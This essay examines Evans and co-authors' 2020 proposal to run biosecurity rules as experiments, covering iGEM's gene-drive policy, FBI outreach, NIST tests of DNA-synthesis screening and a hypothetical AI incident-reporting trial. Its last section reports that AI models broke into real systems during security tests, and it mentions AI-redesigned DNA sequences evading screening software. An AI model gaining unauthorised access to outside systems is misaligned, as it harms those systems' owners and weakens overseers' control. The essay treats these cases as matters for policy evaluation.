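# Biosecurity governance as experiment: the 2020 proposal by Evans and co-authors and its use as a model for AI governance

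## What did Evans and his co-authors propose, and what did they mean by an experiment?

*Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance* (Evans, Beal and colleagues, 2020) is a three-page policy article in the journal *Science*. It defines biosecurity governance as the processes that influence behaviour so as to prevent or deter the misuse of biological science and technology. Its lead author, Sam Weiss Evans, was then a fellow at Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, and his 17 co-authors worked for universities, government laboratories, public health agencies and private firms. They proposed that people who make rules against misuse should treat those rules as experiments. The rule-makers would write down what a rule assumes and what it is meant to change, observe what it does change, compare findings with others who have tried something similar, and revise the rule.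 The article does not discuss artificial intelligence.

### The rules they started from

Most biosecurity rules begin with an agent list, which names the pathogens and toxins whose possession or study the state restricts. The rules generally work by access control, meaning that the state decides who may have the listed agents. In the United States, the Secretaries of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services designate "select agents", and anyone who produces, holds, transfers or uses one needs the government's authorisation. Export controls work the same way. The Australia Group, whose member states use it to harmonise their export rules, keeps a list of organisms that need a licence to leave those states.

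Synthetic DNA complicated this. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had built poliovirus from sequence data and commercially available DNA fragments, without starting from live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how the industry and the government responded (Gerald Epstein was also one of the 2020 co-authors). After the anthrax letters of 2001, the company Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try sequence screening, in which software compared each customer's order with a database of select-agent sequences and a person had to review any match. Five firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 around a common protocol, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. A planned federal requirement has been in doubt since mid-2025.

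Lists of organisms do not cover knowledge, including the results of dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate life-science research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. American oversight of this research grew out of a heated dispute over two 2011 experiments that identified mutations allowing H5N1 avian influenza to spread between mammals. Under the policies that followed, funding agencies and research institutions were asked to review, modify or oversee certain projects. According to Evans and colleagues, these policies rested on the assumption that oversight was feasible only if minimally invasive, so they covered only some kinds of work on some known pathogens. A 2017 policy focused on the properties an organism would have after the experiment, and was the first to address when such research is ethical.

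In July 2019 Evans organised a workshop on "novel practices" in biosecurity governance at the University of Cambridge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which helped run the workshop, says the *Science* article was based on it. In the submitted manuscript, *Experimentation in Biosecurity Governance*, Evans and his co-authors explain that they wanted to move from discussing one security problem at a time to discussing how to share experience and build on it.

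### The argument

List-based rules rest on the beliefs that we already know what to worry about and that we know how to control it. Evans and his co-authors grant that many of the organisations applying the rules recognise how shaky these beliefs are. The gene editor CRISPR and modern methods of reading and assembling genomes now let researchers make organisms and tools that have raised security concerns, whether or not a listed pathogen is involved.

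A government that relies on export controls also makes more specific assumptions. It treats science as a set of separate items, such as specimens or published papers, that officials can stop at a border, and it assumes that threats come from abroad, which leaves out a malicious employee in a domestic laboratory. In a 2018 talk, *This is not your “father’s” biosecurity*, Evans had already reversed the usual assumptions and asked what would follow if technology is widely distributed, borders are porous, the state is no longer the main innovator, and threats can come from anywhere, including nature.

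Evans and colleagues doubt the assumption behind the rules on dual-use research, that scientists are best placed to govern themselves. Scientists may have no training in spotting security risks, they argue, though they may well know how to assess and reduce a risk once someone has identified it. A small survey gives this doubt limited support. In 2018 a student team from Bielefeld collected 249 responses from members of 63 teams in a synthetic-biology competition, and 71 percent did not know the definition of dual-use research of concern, according to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, an article on the competition's experience. Most respondents were students, however, and practising virologists might do better.

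Evans and colleagues then argue that hardly anyone checks such assumptions. New approaches appear as scattered responses to particular gaps. For example, ABSA International, the association of biosafety professionals, noticed that people in the profession increasingly had to judge security as well as safety and did not know how to think about malicious intent. It responded with plans for more training and a global credential. Evans and colleagues want somebody to test claims like the one that training makes research more secure. They base their view that such testing rarely happens on their own "collective experience" of two decades of biosecurity efforts, and did not count which programmes had been evaluated. The experience of 18 people in the field is some evidence, and they ask for a proper review.

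Evans and his co-authors consider testing urgent because, if an untested assumption is wrong, people may find out through a pandemic that began in a laboratory. They therefore want rule-makers to test a wide range of assumptions in ways that give "signals of effectiveness prior to catastrophic events". The article appeared in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Evans was blunter in Harvard Kennedy School's *Rethinking biosecurity governance*, saying that it "should not take hundreds of thousands of corpses around the world" to make us assess the limits of current systems.

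The hard part is deciding what counts as evidence that a rule works. Biological attacks are rare, so even a useless rule can go for years without a visible failure. A rule-maker has to track something more immediate, such as how many risky projects reach a reviewer or how often screening stops harmless work. The article gives only a few examples of such measures.

### What "experiment" means

Evans and colleagues use "experiment" loosely, to mean deliberate social experiments around new technology and policy, marked by uncertainty, lack of control and systematic learning. They propose no randomised trials. They liken the process to the engineer's cycle of designing, building and testing, except that the aim is to govern within a complex, adapting system rather than to control it.

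Evans and his co-authors take the idea from the *Introduction* by van de Poel, Mehos and Asveld (2017) to a book on experimentation beyond the laboratory. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, and his co-editors argue that bringing a technology into society is an experimental process, because many uncertainties shrink only once people use it. Van de Poel (2015) had already argued, in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, that such an experiment has no single trained experimenter and that engineers, companies and governments all take part. They learn by trial and error while the intervention is under way, which he contrasts with scientific learning through hypothesis testing.

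Evans and colleagues do want hypotheses. They never define a "governance hypothesis", but judging by their examples, they mean a testable statement of what a rule should change, for whom and why, based on stated assumptions about the science, the threat and the authorities in charge. Running a governance experiment then means introducing a rule or programme with such a hypothesis, observing what happens and revising the rule or programme. This falls somewhere between van de Poel's trial and error and a scientific trial, because it includes a prediction made in advance but not the control that lets a scientist identify what caused the result.

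Peter Kroes, also a philosopher at Delft, thinks the word "experiment" is misleading. In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2015), he argues that introducing a new technology is not an experiment in the sense natural and social scientists use, especially where the system depends on laws and its operators' conduct as well as on hardware. Biosecurity rules are nearly all law and conduct. Evans and his co-authors concede the lack of control, so the objection does not defeat their proposal, but it limits what anyone can conclude, because misuse might stay rare after a rule changes for reasons unrelated to the rule.

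Van de Poel also set 16 conditions for responsible experiments of this kind, including monitoring, the ability to stop, gradual scaling up, approval by democratically legitimate bodies, and compensation for irreversible harm. The *Science* article has no such list. It is about learning and does not address who may expose the public to an experiment.

Evans and his co-authors use a student competition and a unit of the FBI as their main cases. They discuss agent lists and commercial screening only briefly, mentioning lists as one design choice worth testing and the gene synthesis consortium's screening as an industry effort that "might benefit from a more experimental design". The proposal does not include the tests of screening that other researchers ran later.

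### iGEM and the gene drive

The competition is iGEM, short for International Genetically Engineered Machine. Each year about 6,000 students and community-laboratory members from more than 40 countries take part, in teams that engineer biological systems from standard genetic parts. Safety staff, contractors and a volunteer committee of experts review the projects. Evans and colleagues report that each year iGEM also develops hypotheses about how changes to its safety and security rules might affect teams and improve oversight, and then reviews the cases that tested the system or got past it.

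iGEM had been comparing teams' genetic sequences with those of known pathogens, which raised false alarms and missed work whose possible dangers were unrelated to any known pathogen. These reviews led iGEM to adopt function-based screening, in which it assesses a project or sequence by what it could do rather than by whether it matches a listed organism.

*The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* gives examples of how species-based controls can cover too little or too much. Related organisms share much of their DNA. One smallpox gene of 495 letters differs from its cowpox counterpart by only three, yet the Australia Group's rules leave the cowpox version uncontrolled. A harmless gene, meanwhile, can be controlled because it resembles one from a listed virus. In 2018 a European team wanted to import a gene from an unlisted *Salmonella* strain with a close relative on the list. Canadian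 experts were not certain whether the shipment needed a licence, and the team avoided the question by finding a supplier inside the European Union. Another team that year realised that the bacterium it was designing to recycle electronic waste might also damage working electronics, a risk that no pathogen list covers. The article also describes a problem with function-based control, which is that somebody must still draw up a list by deciding which functions to restrict and how certain a prediction must be.

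The best-documented case concerns a gene drive, a genetic construct that biases inheritance so that a trait can spread quickly through a population. Evans and colleagues use it to illustrate the value of identifying difficult cases fast. In 2016, a student team claimed to be developing a gene drive. iGEM worked with the team and outside experts to establish what the team had done, and became one of the first organisations with a policy on gene drives. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022) give a less flattering account of the case in *iGEM and Gene Drives*.

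iGEM's committee had discussed gene drives in September 2015 and thought it had several years to write a policy. It had less than one. Within 11 months of a key paper that demonstrated the principle in yeast, a team from the University of Minnesota had a project of its own, also in yeast, which paired a drive with a second construct to reverse it. iGEM found out only when the students arrived at the end of the competition to present their work. They had filled in the safety form, and a certified biorisk professional had read it without raising a flag. The university's biosafety office had no reporting requirement for gene drives and did not know about the project. Nothing in it came from a pathogen, an export-controlled organism or an invasive species, which were the sorts of thing that iGEM's screening would have caught. The students never got a working drive, though some components functioned,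 and leading researchers did not consider the project dangerous. Millett and colleagues call it a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

After detection failed, committee members responded quickly. They drafted a policy during the competition's final event in October 2016, had leading gene-drive researchers review it, and published it the following February. The policy bars gene drives unless the committee grants an exception. To get an exception, a team must rule out environmental release, show that the work is safe, and go through its plans with an experienced gene-drive researcher and a current or former regulator.

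The committee had defined a gene drive by its function, so that new techniques would not make the definition obsolete. Three teams in 2017 and three in 2018 mistakenly declared gene-drive projects. Some were inserting genes at random sites, and others were working in body cells, which pass nothing on to offspring. The committee treated these mistakes as a fault in its definition and added explicit exclusions for the 2019 competition. No team had declared a gene drive between then and the case study. While writing the case study, the authors found and fixed one more ambiguity.

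iGEM did learn from this, about a fault it could count. It is harder to say whether the policy keeps gene drives under control. iGEM has seen no gene-drive research since 2016, and Millett and colleagues suggest that iGEM's clear disapproval, the extra paperwork and the attention in training may have put teams off. Students may also have lost interest, or done such work without recognising it, since iGEM knows that some teams each year are unfamiliar with its rules. The study has no comparison that would separate these explanations.

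It is also partly a self-assessment. Piers Millett and Tessa Alexanian worked for iGEM, and Evans and another co-author, Megan Palmer, were on its safety committee when the 2020 article appeared. The article discloses this connection. Evans and his co-authors reported an embarrassing failure, which counts in their favour, but an outsider might have chosen other measures of success.

### The FBI's outreach to biologists

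The FBI's Biological Countermeasures Unit acted on a clear theory but never set out to test it. About a decade before the *Science* article, the unit decided that it had to keep up with advances in biology and get to know the people making them, in universities, companies and do-it-yourself laboratories. Evans and colleagues reconstruct its reasoning from its early presentations. The unit held that biology differs from nuclear or chemical security because pathogens already exist in the environment and many kinds of people worldwide study them for good reasons, so governance should be just as dispersed, and collaborative instead of top-down. *Experimentation in Biosecurity Governance* describes how the agent in charge, Edward You, assured his audience that the FBI was "here to help. Really," playing on the contrast with the Bureau's public image.

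The FBI did gather a baseline. *FAS Releases Survey Results on the Attitudes of Scientists Toward Law Enforcement* describes a survey that the Federation of American Scientists ran with the FBI and published in December 2008. It was sent to 10,969 scientists, and 1,332 completed it. Of those, 76 percent felt that law enforcement officers did not understand their work, and 71 percent felt that the agencies cared more about restricting research for security than about its scientific value. Only 15 percent reported having had any professional contact with law enforcement themselves. Because only about one in eight scientists replied, people with strong feelings may be over-represented, but asking the same questions again later could still have shown whether opinion had changed.

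Evans and colleagues argue that the FBI would have learned more by treating collaboration as a hypothesis and choosing its measures of success at the start. They suggest collecting structured feedback from community laboratories and having field offices routinely share their procedures for building relationships. They also recommend working with social scientists, who can identify assumptions and suggest alternatives. In his 2018 talk, Evans had noted that people outside classified work widely considered the programme helpful, and that its legacy would be unclear if key members left.

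Even good data on helpfulness would have measured only trust. For the outreach to work as intended, scientists who trust the FBI must also report things they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and some of those reports must prevent harm. The number and quality of reports would have been a measure of whether trust leads to reporting, and this data can be collected without an attack taking place.

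### Sharing results, and the limits the authors admit

The rest of the advice is about learning from other people's experiments. Evans and colleagues want organisations to share case studies promptly, including failures and near misses, as iGEM did with the gene drive. They also want separate communities to compare results, and they name possible channels, including the expert meetings of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, leadership programmes at Johns Hopkins and Stanford, and networks of community laboratories. They say such learning usually depends on ad hoc meetings and on publications by people who happen to want to share.

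People have good reasons to keep quiet. Publishing a case that the rules fail to cover can be an information hazard, meaning that the knowledge itself may help someone do harm. Evans and his co-authors think that governance processes may be safer to discuss than specific gaps, but the two cannot always be separated. The gene-drive study, for example, is useful largely because it sets out what the screening did not look for. Companies also protect their reputations and intellectual property, governments classify information, and lessons from a classified facility do not easily reach a community laboratory. Many regions have no biosecurity governance at all, and basic oversight there is already a major challenge, even without comparing different versions of it.

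Evans and his co-authors acknowledge a deeper problem with treating governance as an experiment. Experimenters expect some designs to fail, but officials design security rules to avoid catastrophic failure. They ask for early signals but otherwise leave this problem unresolved. In practice, the method suits failures that a system can survive. iGEM could learn from missing a gene drive in a student project because the gene drive was in yeast and did not work. It could not have learned in the same way from an escaped pandemic virus.

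Evans and his co-authors' immediate request was for philanthropies, governments and others to fund a review of existing biosecurity governance experiments. The review would examine how people carry out these experiments in practice, and would extend to industry and to regions with little or no governance. Its findings could then inform the redesign of policy. Speaking later in Washington, Evans called the American system for governing biotechnology "fragmented, reactive and outdated", as CSPO's *Advisor* reports, and in 2026 he proposed his own reforms.

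## Have biosecurity rules been tested since 2020, and what did the tests show?

Sequence screening has better test data than other biosecurity measures, partly because the tests are easy to score. A tester can give a supplier's software a DNA sequence whose status is already known and see whether it is flagged. Much of the data comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Under a policy issued in November 2026, NIST will also decide which screening software is good enough for federally funded science. Agent lists and the oversight of dual-use research are harder to test, and there is less evidence about them.

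### How well the software performs

NIST first needed a set of sequences with agreed classifications as dangerous or harmless. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) built one from fragments 200 DNA letters long, as they describe in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*. The dangerous fragments came from disease-related genes and occurred only in regulated organisms. The harmless ones came from bacteria and viruses that are not known pathogens. The team removed the labels from 999 fragments and had six screening programs classify them. Jacob Beal, who was second author on the 2020 *Science* article, took part.

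Every program detected at least 95 percent of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97 percent of all fragments correctly. All six matched NIST's classifications on 923 of the 999 fragments. NIST reviewed the rest with the developers and found that most of the disagreements were about definitions. Federal guidance had never defined exactly which genes count as ordinary cell machinery, for instance, so developers drew that line in different places. Of the 33 false alarms, 17 involved a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives. An older version of one program had raised more false alarms than the others, but the program caught up after its developer joined an industry effort to harmonise databases. Evans and his co-authors had hoped for this kind of learning between organisations.

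The scores are high partly because NIST deliberately chose unambiguous sequences. The set tests whether a program meets a minimum standard, so a program could do well on it and still struggle with hard cases.

*Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a monthly test that NIST began in August 2025 for companies that sell DNA. NIST runs the test through the research organisation MITRE and two biosecurity organisations, IBBIS and SecureDNA. A company receives 1,000 sequences, marks each one "flag" or "no flag", and returns its answers for scoring. Of these sequences, 200 are dangerous, 200 are harmless and 600 do not count towards the score. NIST receives the results without the companies' names. It uses comments from companies to adjust later tests, and removes sequences that turn out not to be dangerous.

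To pass, a company must score above 0.95 on sensitivity, the share of dangerous items that are flagged, and above 0.75 on accuracy, the share of all graded items that the company classifies correctly. As of July 2026, the median sensitivity was 0.9675 and the median accuracy was 0.9788.

A sensitivity of 0.9675 means 6 or 7 misses among the 200 dangerous sequences. If NIST calculates accuracy on the 400 graded sequences, 0.9788 means 8 or 9 errors in total, which leaves roughly 2 false alarms among the 200 harmless sequences. The false-alarm figure is an estimate, since the company with the median sensitivity may not be the one with the median accuracy.

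A rate of two false alarms in 200 is a bigger problem in real trade than in the test, because half of the test's graded sequences are dangerous and very few real orders are. Suppose that suppliers receive 100,000 orders, that 10 of them contain a dangerous sequence, and that the error rates from the test hold. The software would catch 9 or 10 of the dangerous orders and would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 100 would be right, and some of the correct flags would be on orders from scientists with a good reason to want the sequence. Somebody has to review every flag, and Laird and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can tire reviewers until they miss a real one.

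The pass marks do little to prevent this. If NIST calculates accuracy as assumed above, a company could catch all 200 dangerous sequences, flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones, and still pass. At that rate, it would flag nearly half of all orders in the example above. A separate limit on false alarms would be more informative than an overall accuracy score.

### What the monthly test cannot measure

Suppliers that do not screen orders have no reason to take a screening test. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. NIST's summary gives medians without the number of companies they are based on, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the market performs this well.

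In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set targets for the wider market. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests in which the tester plays an adversary. They also want to prevent attackers from working out which suppliers might let an order through. This goal limits how openly testers can share results and is a good reason for NIST to collect them without names, but other rule-makers then learn less from each failure.

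The monthly test also involves no customer and no attempt at deception. In practice, a supplier has to judge who is ordering as well as what they order. NIST saw some of this in 2025, when it placed twelve trial orders that suppliers might be expected to question. Suppliers processed three without follow-up and nine after some follow-up. They may not have screened the three at all, or they may have screened them and recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. A federal agency is a poor stand-in for a suspicious buyer, and twelve orders are too few to estimate an error rate. A 2024 purchasing test by other researchers had a similar weakness. According to Epstein and colleagues, most suppliers filled the orders, and the industry's consortium replied that the suppliers had known the orders came from prominent laboratories.

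In *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, Beal and Alexanian (2025) report that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US non-profit, has also been sending orders to companies to study the whole process, including customer checks. They consider this harder than testing software because it depends on conversations between people and the standards for judging a customer's legitimacy are less settled.

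AI adds to the problem of evasion. A 2025 study found that some screening programs missed sequences that AI tools had redesigned, although an update caught nearly all of them. One response is function-based screening, which iGEM adopted for its student projects. However, *Beyond Sequence Similarity* (Able, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) lists how to evaluate this kind of screening as an unsolved problem.

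Nobody has measured how much harm screening prevents, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so directly. In *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, Gillum and Moritz (2025) note that there has been no confirmed malicious incident involving synthetic DNA or RNA, which they take as a sign that policy is responding to hypothetical threats. The lack of incidents could also mean that screening has deterred people. As with other biosecurity rules, the practical measures are intermediate ones, such as how many suppliers screen and how often a realistic test order gets through.

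### How testing reached federal policy

The White House issued a new policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening on 5 November 2026, ending the uncertainty that followed the executive order of May 2025. That order had withdrawn a 2024 framework under which suppliers would only have had to attest that they complied. Epstein and colleagues report that no formal method for verifying compliance had emerged. Under the new policy, NIST will write screening standards and check screening services against them, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

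The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, gives more detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must send every order of 50 or more letters through a verified screening service, check their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will run adversarial tests on both suppliers and screening services. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and calls for a review at least every four years.

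Mehta and Hopkins had argued a month earlier that a screening mandate risks becoming a formality without a good way to check that screening works. They thought NIST's benchmarks had matured enough to support a broader requirement. The policy followed the order that Evans and his co-authors would have wanted, in that a working test existed before the government made verification compulsory. The test had shown that screening can be checked, but not that compulsory screening makes misuse less likely.

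The July 2026 scores also may not reliably predict performance under the new policy. NIST built its benchmark from fragments of 200 letters and is still preparing a version for the 50-letter threshold. Shorter sequences are more likely to cause false alarms, which is one reason suppliers did not screen them in the past. The policy also requires screening services to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If only one flag in 100 is correct, investigators could receive many reports about ordinary research.

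A phased start and a review every four years give officials a chance to learn from the policy, but they will need something to judge it against. Gillum and Moritz, who have both worked in biosafety compliance, had asked for pilots at different kinds of institution before any national rollout, with data on cost, delay and unintended effects. They also wanted reviews every three to five years, a range that includes the policy's four-year interval, and wanted test results, near misses or new technology to be able to trigger changes. For example, the first review could test the governance hypothesis that the share of undercover test orders filled without any check will halve by 2029, while the median delay for legitimate customers stays under two days. These figures are invented, but officials could choose real ones now and collect a baseline before the policy takes full effect.

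The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. An estimated 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many suppliers may screen everyone because they also serve federally funded laboratories, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Wang (王, 2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. She also notes that the policy applies only in the United States.

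Money is another weakness, because NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Wang reports that Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the funds. Universities will also have more to do, and Gillum and Moritz say that university biosafety offices commonly have fewer than three full-time professionals. If NIST cannot afford regular adversarial testing, verification could be limited to checking software against known sequences, which is easier.

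### Agent lists and dual-use research

Oversight of dual-use research has changed just as much since 2020 but has been measured far less. In May 2024 the government published a policy that combined the existing rules on dual-use research of concern with those on pathogens that could cause pandemics. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the executive order rescinded it the day before.

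Institutions had already spent a year preparing for the policy. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (Gillum, 2025) describes universities that searched their research inventories, rewrote protocols and trained staff, and some that converted laboratories to higher levels of containment. Because the policy never took effect, they did much of the work a new rule requires, but nobody found out whether the rule worked. The order did not explicitly repeal the older policies of 2014 and 2017, so institutions were unsure which rules still applied.

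The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months. The White House approved it on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. The policy bars federal funding for research that poses the highest risks to society without benefits to match, including "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each review a project and attest that it does not fall into a prohibited category. The policy also provides for audits and an independent review body.

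ASPR expects the policy to streamline oversight and restore public trust in research, but its summary includes no measure of either. The government could test these predictions by timing reviews under the old and new rules and repeating a survey of public trust. Even if an audit shows that an institution completed its reviews, it cannot show that the reviewers stopped the right projects.

The available research on dual-use oversight is mostly about how institutions apply the rules. Gillum's surveys and interviews with biosafety officers and scientists found that institutions differ widely in how they interpret federal requirements and how well they can carry them out. He concludes that oversight is too strict in some cases and too weak in others. Gillum and Moritz also say that confusing, overlapping rules lead some people to flag harmless work to protect themselves and others to avoid high-risk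 fields. This is useful evidence from people who do the work, but it does not measure safety, because scientists who avoid a risky field might make the world safer or might leave a vaccine undeveloped.

Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, are more critical of the rules on select agents, dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. They write that these policies "were rarely evaluated or consistently implemented", and that some would not have prevented the incidents that prompted them. Their article, like the 2020 one, gives no count of evaluations, and they wrote it in support of a reform bill.

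Part of the difficulty is that research proposals have no agreed correct decisions against which to check a committee's. NIST can label a DNA fragment because regulators have listed the organism it came from, but experts often disagree about whether an experiment is too dangerous to do. A funding agency could still send the same invented proposals to many review committees and compare their decisions. This would measure consistency rather than safety, but if one committee approved a proposal that another prohibited, the agency would know that at least one had misjudged the risk.

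### Rules as prototypes

Evans now works at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which published a briefing paper in 2026 with him as its contact. FAS argues that American biosecurity follows a cycle of "whoops then fix", in which the government waits for something to go wrong, uses the most readily available tool and seldom checks whether that worked. FAS also thinks that existing tools determine which dangers officials notice. For example, a scientist who doesn't work with select agents may conclude that their research raises no security concerns.

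FAS wants officials to treat rules as prototypes and test them before full deployment. The tests could range from informal pilots to regulatory sandboxes, which are legal arrangements for trying a product or rule under supervision before wider use. Participants would have legal protection, and officials would measure meaningful results instead of mere compliance. In DNA screening, a few suppliers might try a new customer check while a regulator sent them test orders and recorded delays. Protection from penalties would reduce one obstacle to sharing that the 2020 proposal faced, suppliers' incentive to hide their failures. But the results might not apply to the whole market, because the suppliers that volunteer are likely to be the careful ones.

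FAS also recommends that the government manage oversight "like software, with version control". Programmers use version control to record every change to a program, so they can see what changed and restore an earlier version. A regulator that worked this way would update its rules routinely and record what each update was meant to fix. Updating rules quickly is not enough on its own. The 2024 dual-use policy had a successor within about two years, but the policy was withdrawn before it took effect, so its successor could not draw on any results from it.

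These ideas turn the 2020 proposal into duties for a government body. FAS says such a body could have put synthetic DNA screening in place within 18 months instead of two decades, but that is a guess about an institution that does not exist. The idea that one consolidated body would learn faster than many scattered ones is also a hypothesis, and a new agency is much harder to pilot than a screening rule.

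The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026, would take a first step. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. It would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and set up audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. It would also give the White House 90 days to assess biosecurity oversight, including its effectiveness, and to hear from practitioners. The findings would be used in a plan that could merge some existing bodies.

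Ninety days leaves little time to produce new evidence, so the assessment will mostly have to collect what already exists. If Evans, Lim and Jeffery are right that the government rarely evaluated its policies, the assessment will find little about their effects, and the most useful result may be a list of what to start measuring. Congress has not passed the bill. A different House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills were still pending on 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them and aim for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

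The 2020 request has therefore been met in part, mainly for sequence screening. NIST regularly tests screening software, companies help to improve the tests, and federal policy now depends on verification. But officials have not yet tested whether the screening rule reduces the chance of misuse. For agent lists and dual-use research, the government has revised or replaced rules without first finding out what the old ones achieved. The bill's assessment would also be narrower than the review Evans and his co-authors wanted, because it would cover only American oversight.

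## What would it mean to run AI rules as experiments, and how far is this done?

The 2020 proposal has had little visible influence outside biosecurity. The clearest attempt to extend it comes from the funder Sentinel Bio. In November 2026 Monrad and colleagues wrote, with a link to the *Science* article, that a successful campaign for DNA screening will hold lessons for managing "other powerful (bio)technologies". These lessons are practical skills, such as checking customers, setting international standards and quickly redrafting policy language before it becomes regulation. The phrase "(bio)technologies" could include AI, but Monrad and colleagues don't apply the article to AI rules.

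No prominent work on AI governance builds on the article, though less prominent work may. Some writers have reached similar ideas from other starting points. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) draws on complexity theory, which studies systems whose parts keep adapting to one another. It recommends trying out regulatory ideas in computer simulations, so that policies become "hypotheses to be tested, revised, and iterated". Mistakes in a simulation harm nobody, but the results depend on the modeller's assumptions about how companies behave, and Evans and his co-authors wanted to test that kind of assumption in practice.

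De Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2022) approach experimental governance from policy design. In *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies*, they ask how governments can make experimentation a normal part of writing rules for technologies such as AI. The paper comes from the think tank Demos Helsinki and from Open Loop, a programme run by Meta, which has a commercial interest in how the rules turn out.

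In *Catching bugs* (2023), Anderson-Samways and Acharya draw lessons for AI regulation from an older set of biosecurity rules, the US select agent programme. They note that governments have little AI expertise, that AI risks are hard to forecast, and that some risks may arise during a model's training. The programme has decades of experience behind it, but it is also the kind of list-based control whose assumptions Evans and colleagues wanted tested, so an AI regulator that copied it could inherit those assumptions.

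### Hazards, safeguards and rules

Testing in AI policy can mean at least three things. Researchers can test whether a hazard exists, for example whether a chatbot helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Engineers can test whether a safeguard works, such as a filter meant to block requests for help with weapons. Governments can test whether a rule changes what people do and reduces harm. If a law required the filter, they would check whether developers keep it running and whether people with bad intentions switch to a model without one.

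A safeguard's success is little evidence that the rule requiring it works. A filter might block nearly every dangerous request in a test while the law requiring it achieves almost nothing, because the people it was meant to stop use something else. NIST's tests of DNA screening have the same limitation. The 2020 proposal is mainly about rules, while most published AI testing is about hazards and safeguards.

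### An illustration: a duty to report serious incidents

Suppose a government requires AI developers to report serious incidents to a public office within 15 days. A serious incident might be that a model gains access to an outside computer system without permission, or that a safeguard against weapons misuse stops working. California and the European Union have both passed laws that create duties of this kind, but the experiment described below and its figures are hypothetical.

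The duty can help only if developers notice their incidents and currently keep some of them quiet. The office must also understand the reports well enough to warn other developers, and those developers must act on the warnings.

Recent experience casts doubt on the assumption that developers notice such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It disclosed three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in August while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The count rose from three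 to four because Anthropic searched further, with no change in how its models behaved.

A regulator that only counted reports would have the same problem, so the experiment needs a measure that doesn't depend on what developers choose to report. Independent auditors could search a random sample of each developer's logs, using the same method everywhere and starting six months before the duty takes effect. This would provide a baseline for how many serious incidents occurred, how many the developer had noticed, and how many it had disclosed to anyone outside.

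Suppose the duty covers twelve developers. The office chooses six by lot to start reporting in January, and the other six start a year later. The office predicts that after a year the first six will have reported at least 80 percent of the serious incidents that auditors find in their logs, while the share in the waiting group will hardly have changed. It also predicts that within two years it will see half as many incidents that repeat a cause it has already warned about. The office would also track the median delay before a report and the staff time each report takes.

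Suppose auditors find 20 incidents in the first group's logs before the duty begins, and the developers had disclosed 5 of them. A year later the auditors find 16, and the developers had reported 13. Incidents have fallen by a fifth, but reports have more than doubled because the share reported has risen from 25 to 81 percent. Someone who saw only the reports could think incidents were rising. If the waiting group went from 5 disclosed out of 20 to 6 out of 19 over the same year, the duty probably caused most of the first group's rise in reporting. The evidence that it reduced incidents would be much weaker, because a difference of three or four could easily be chance.

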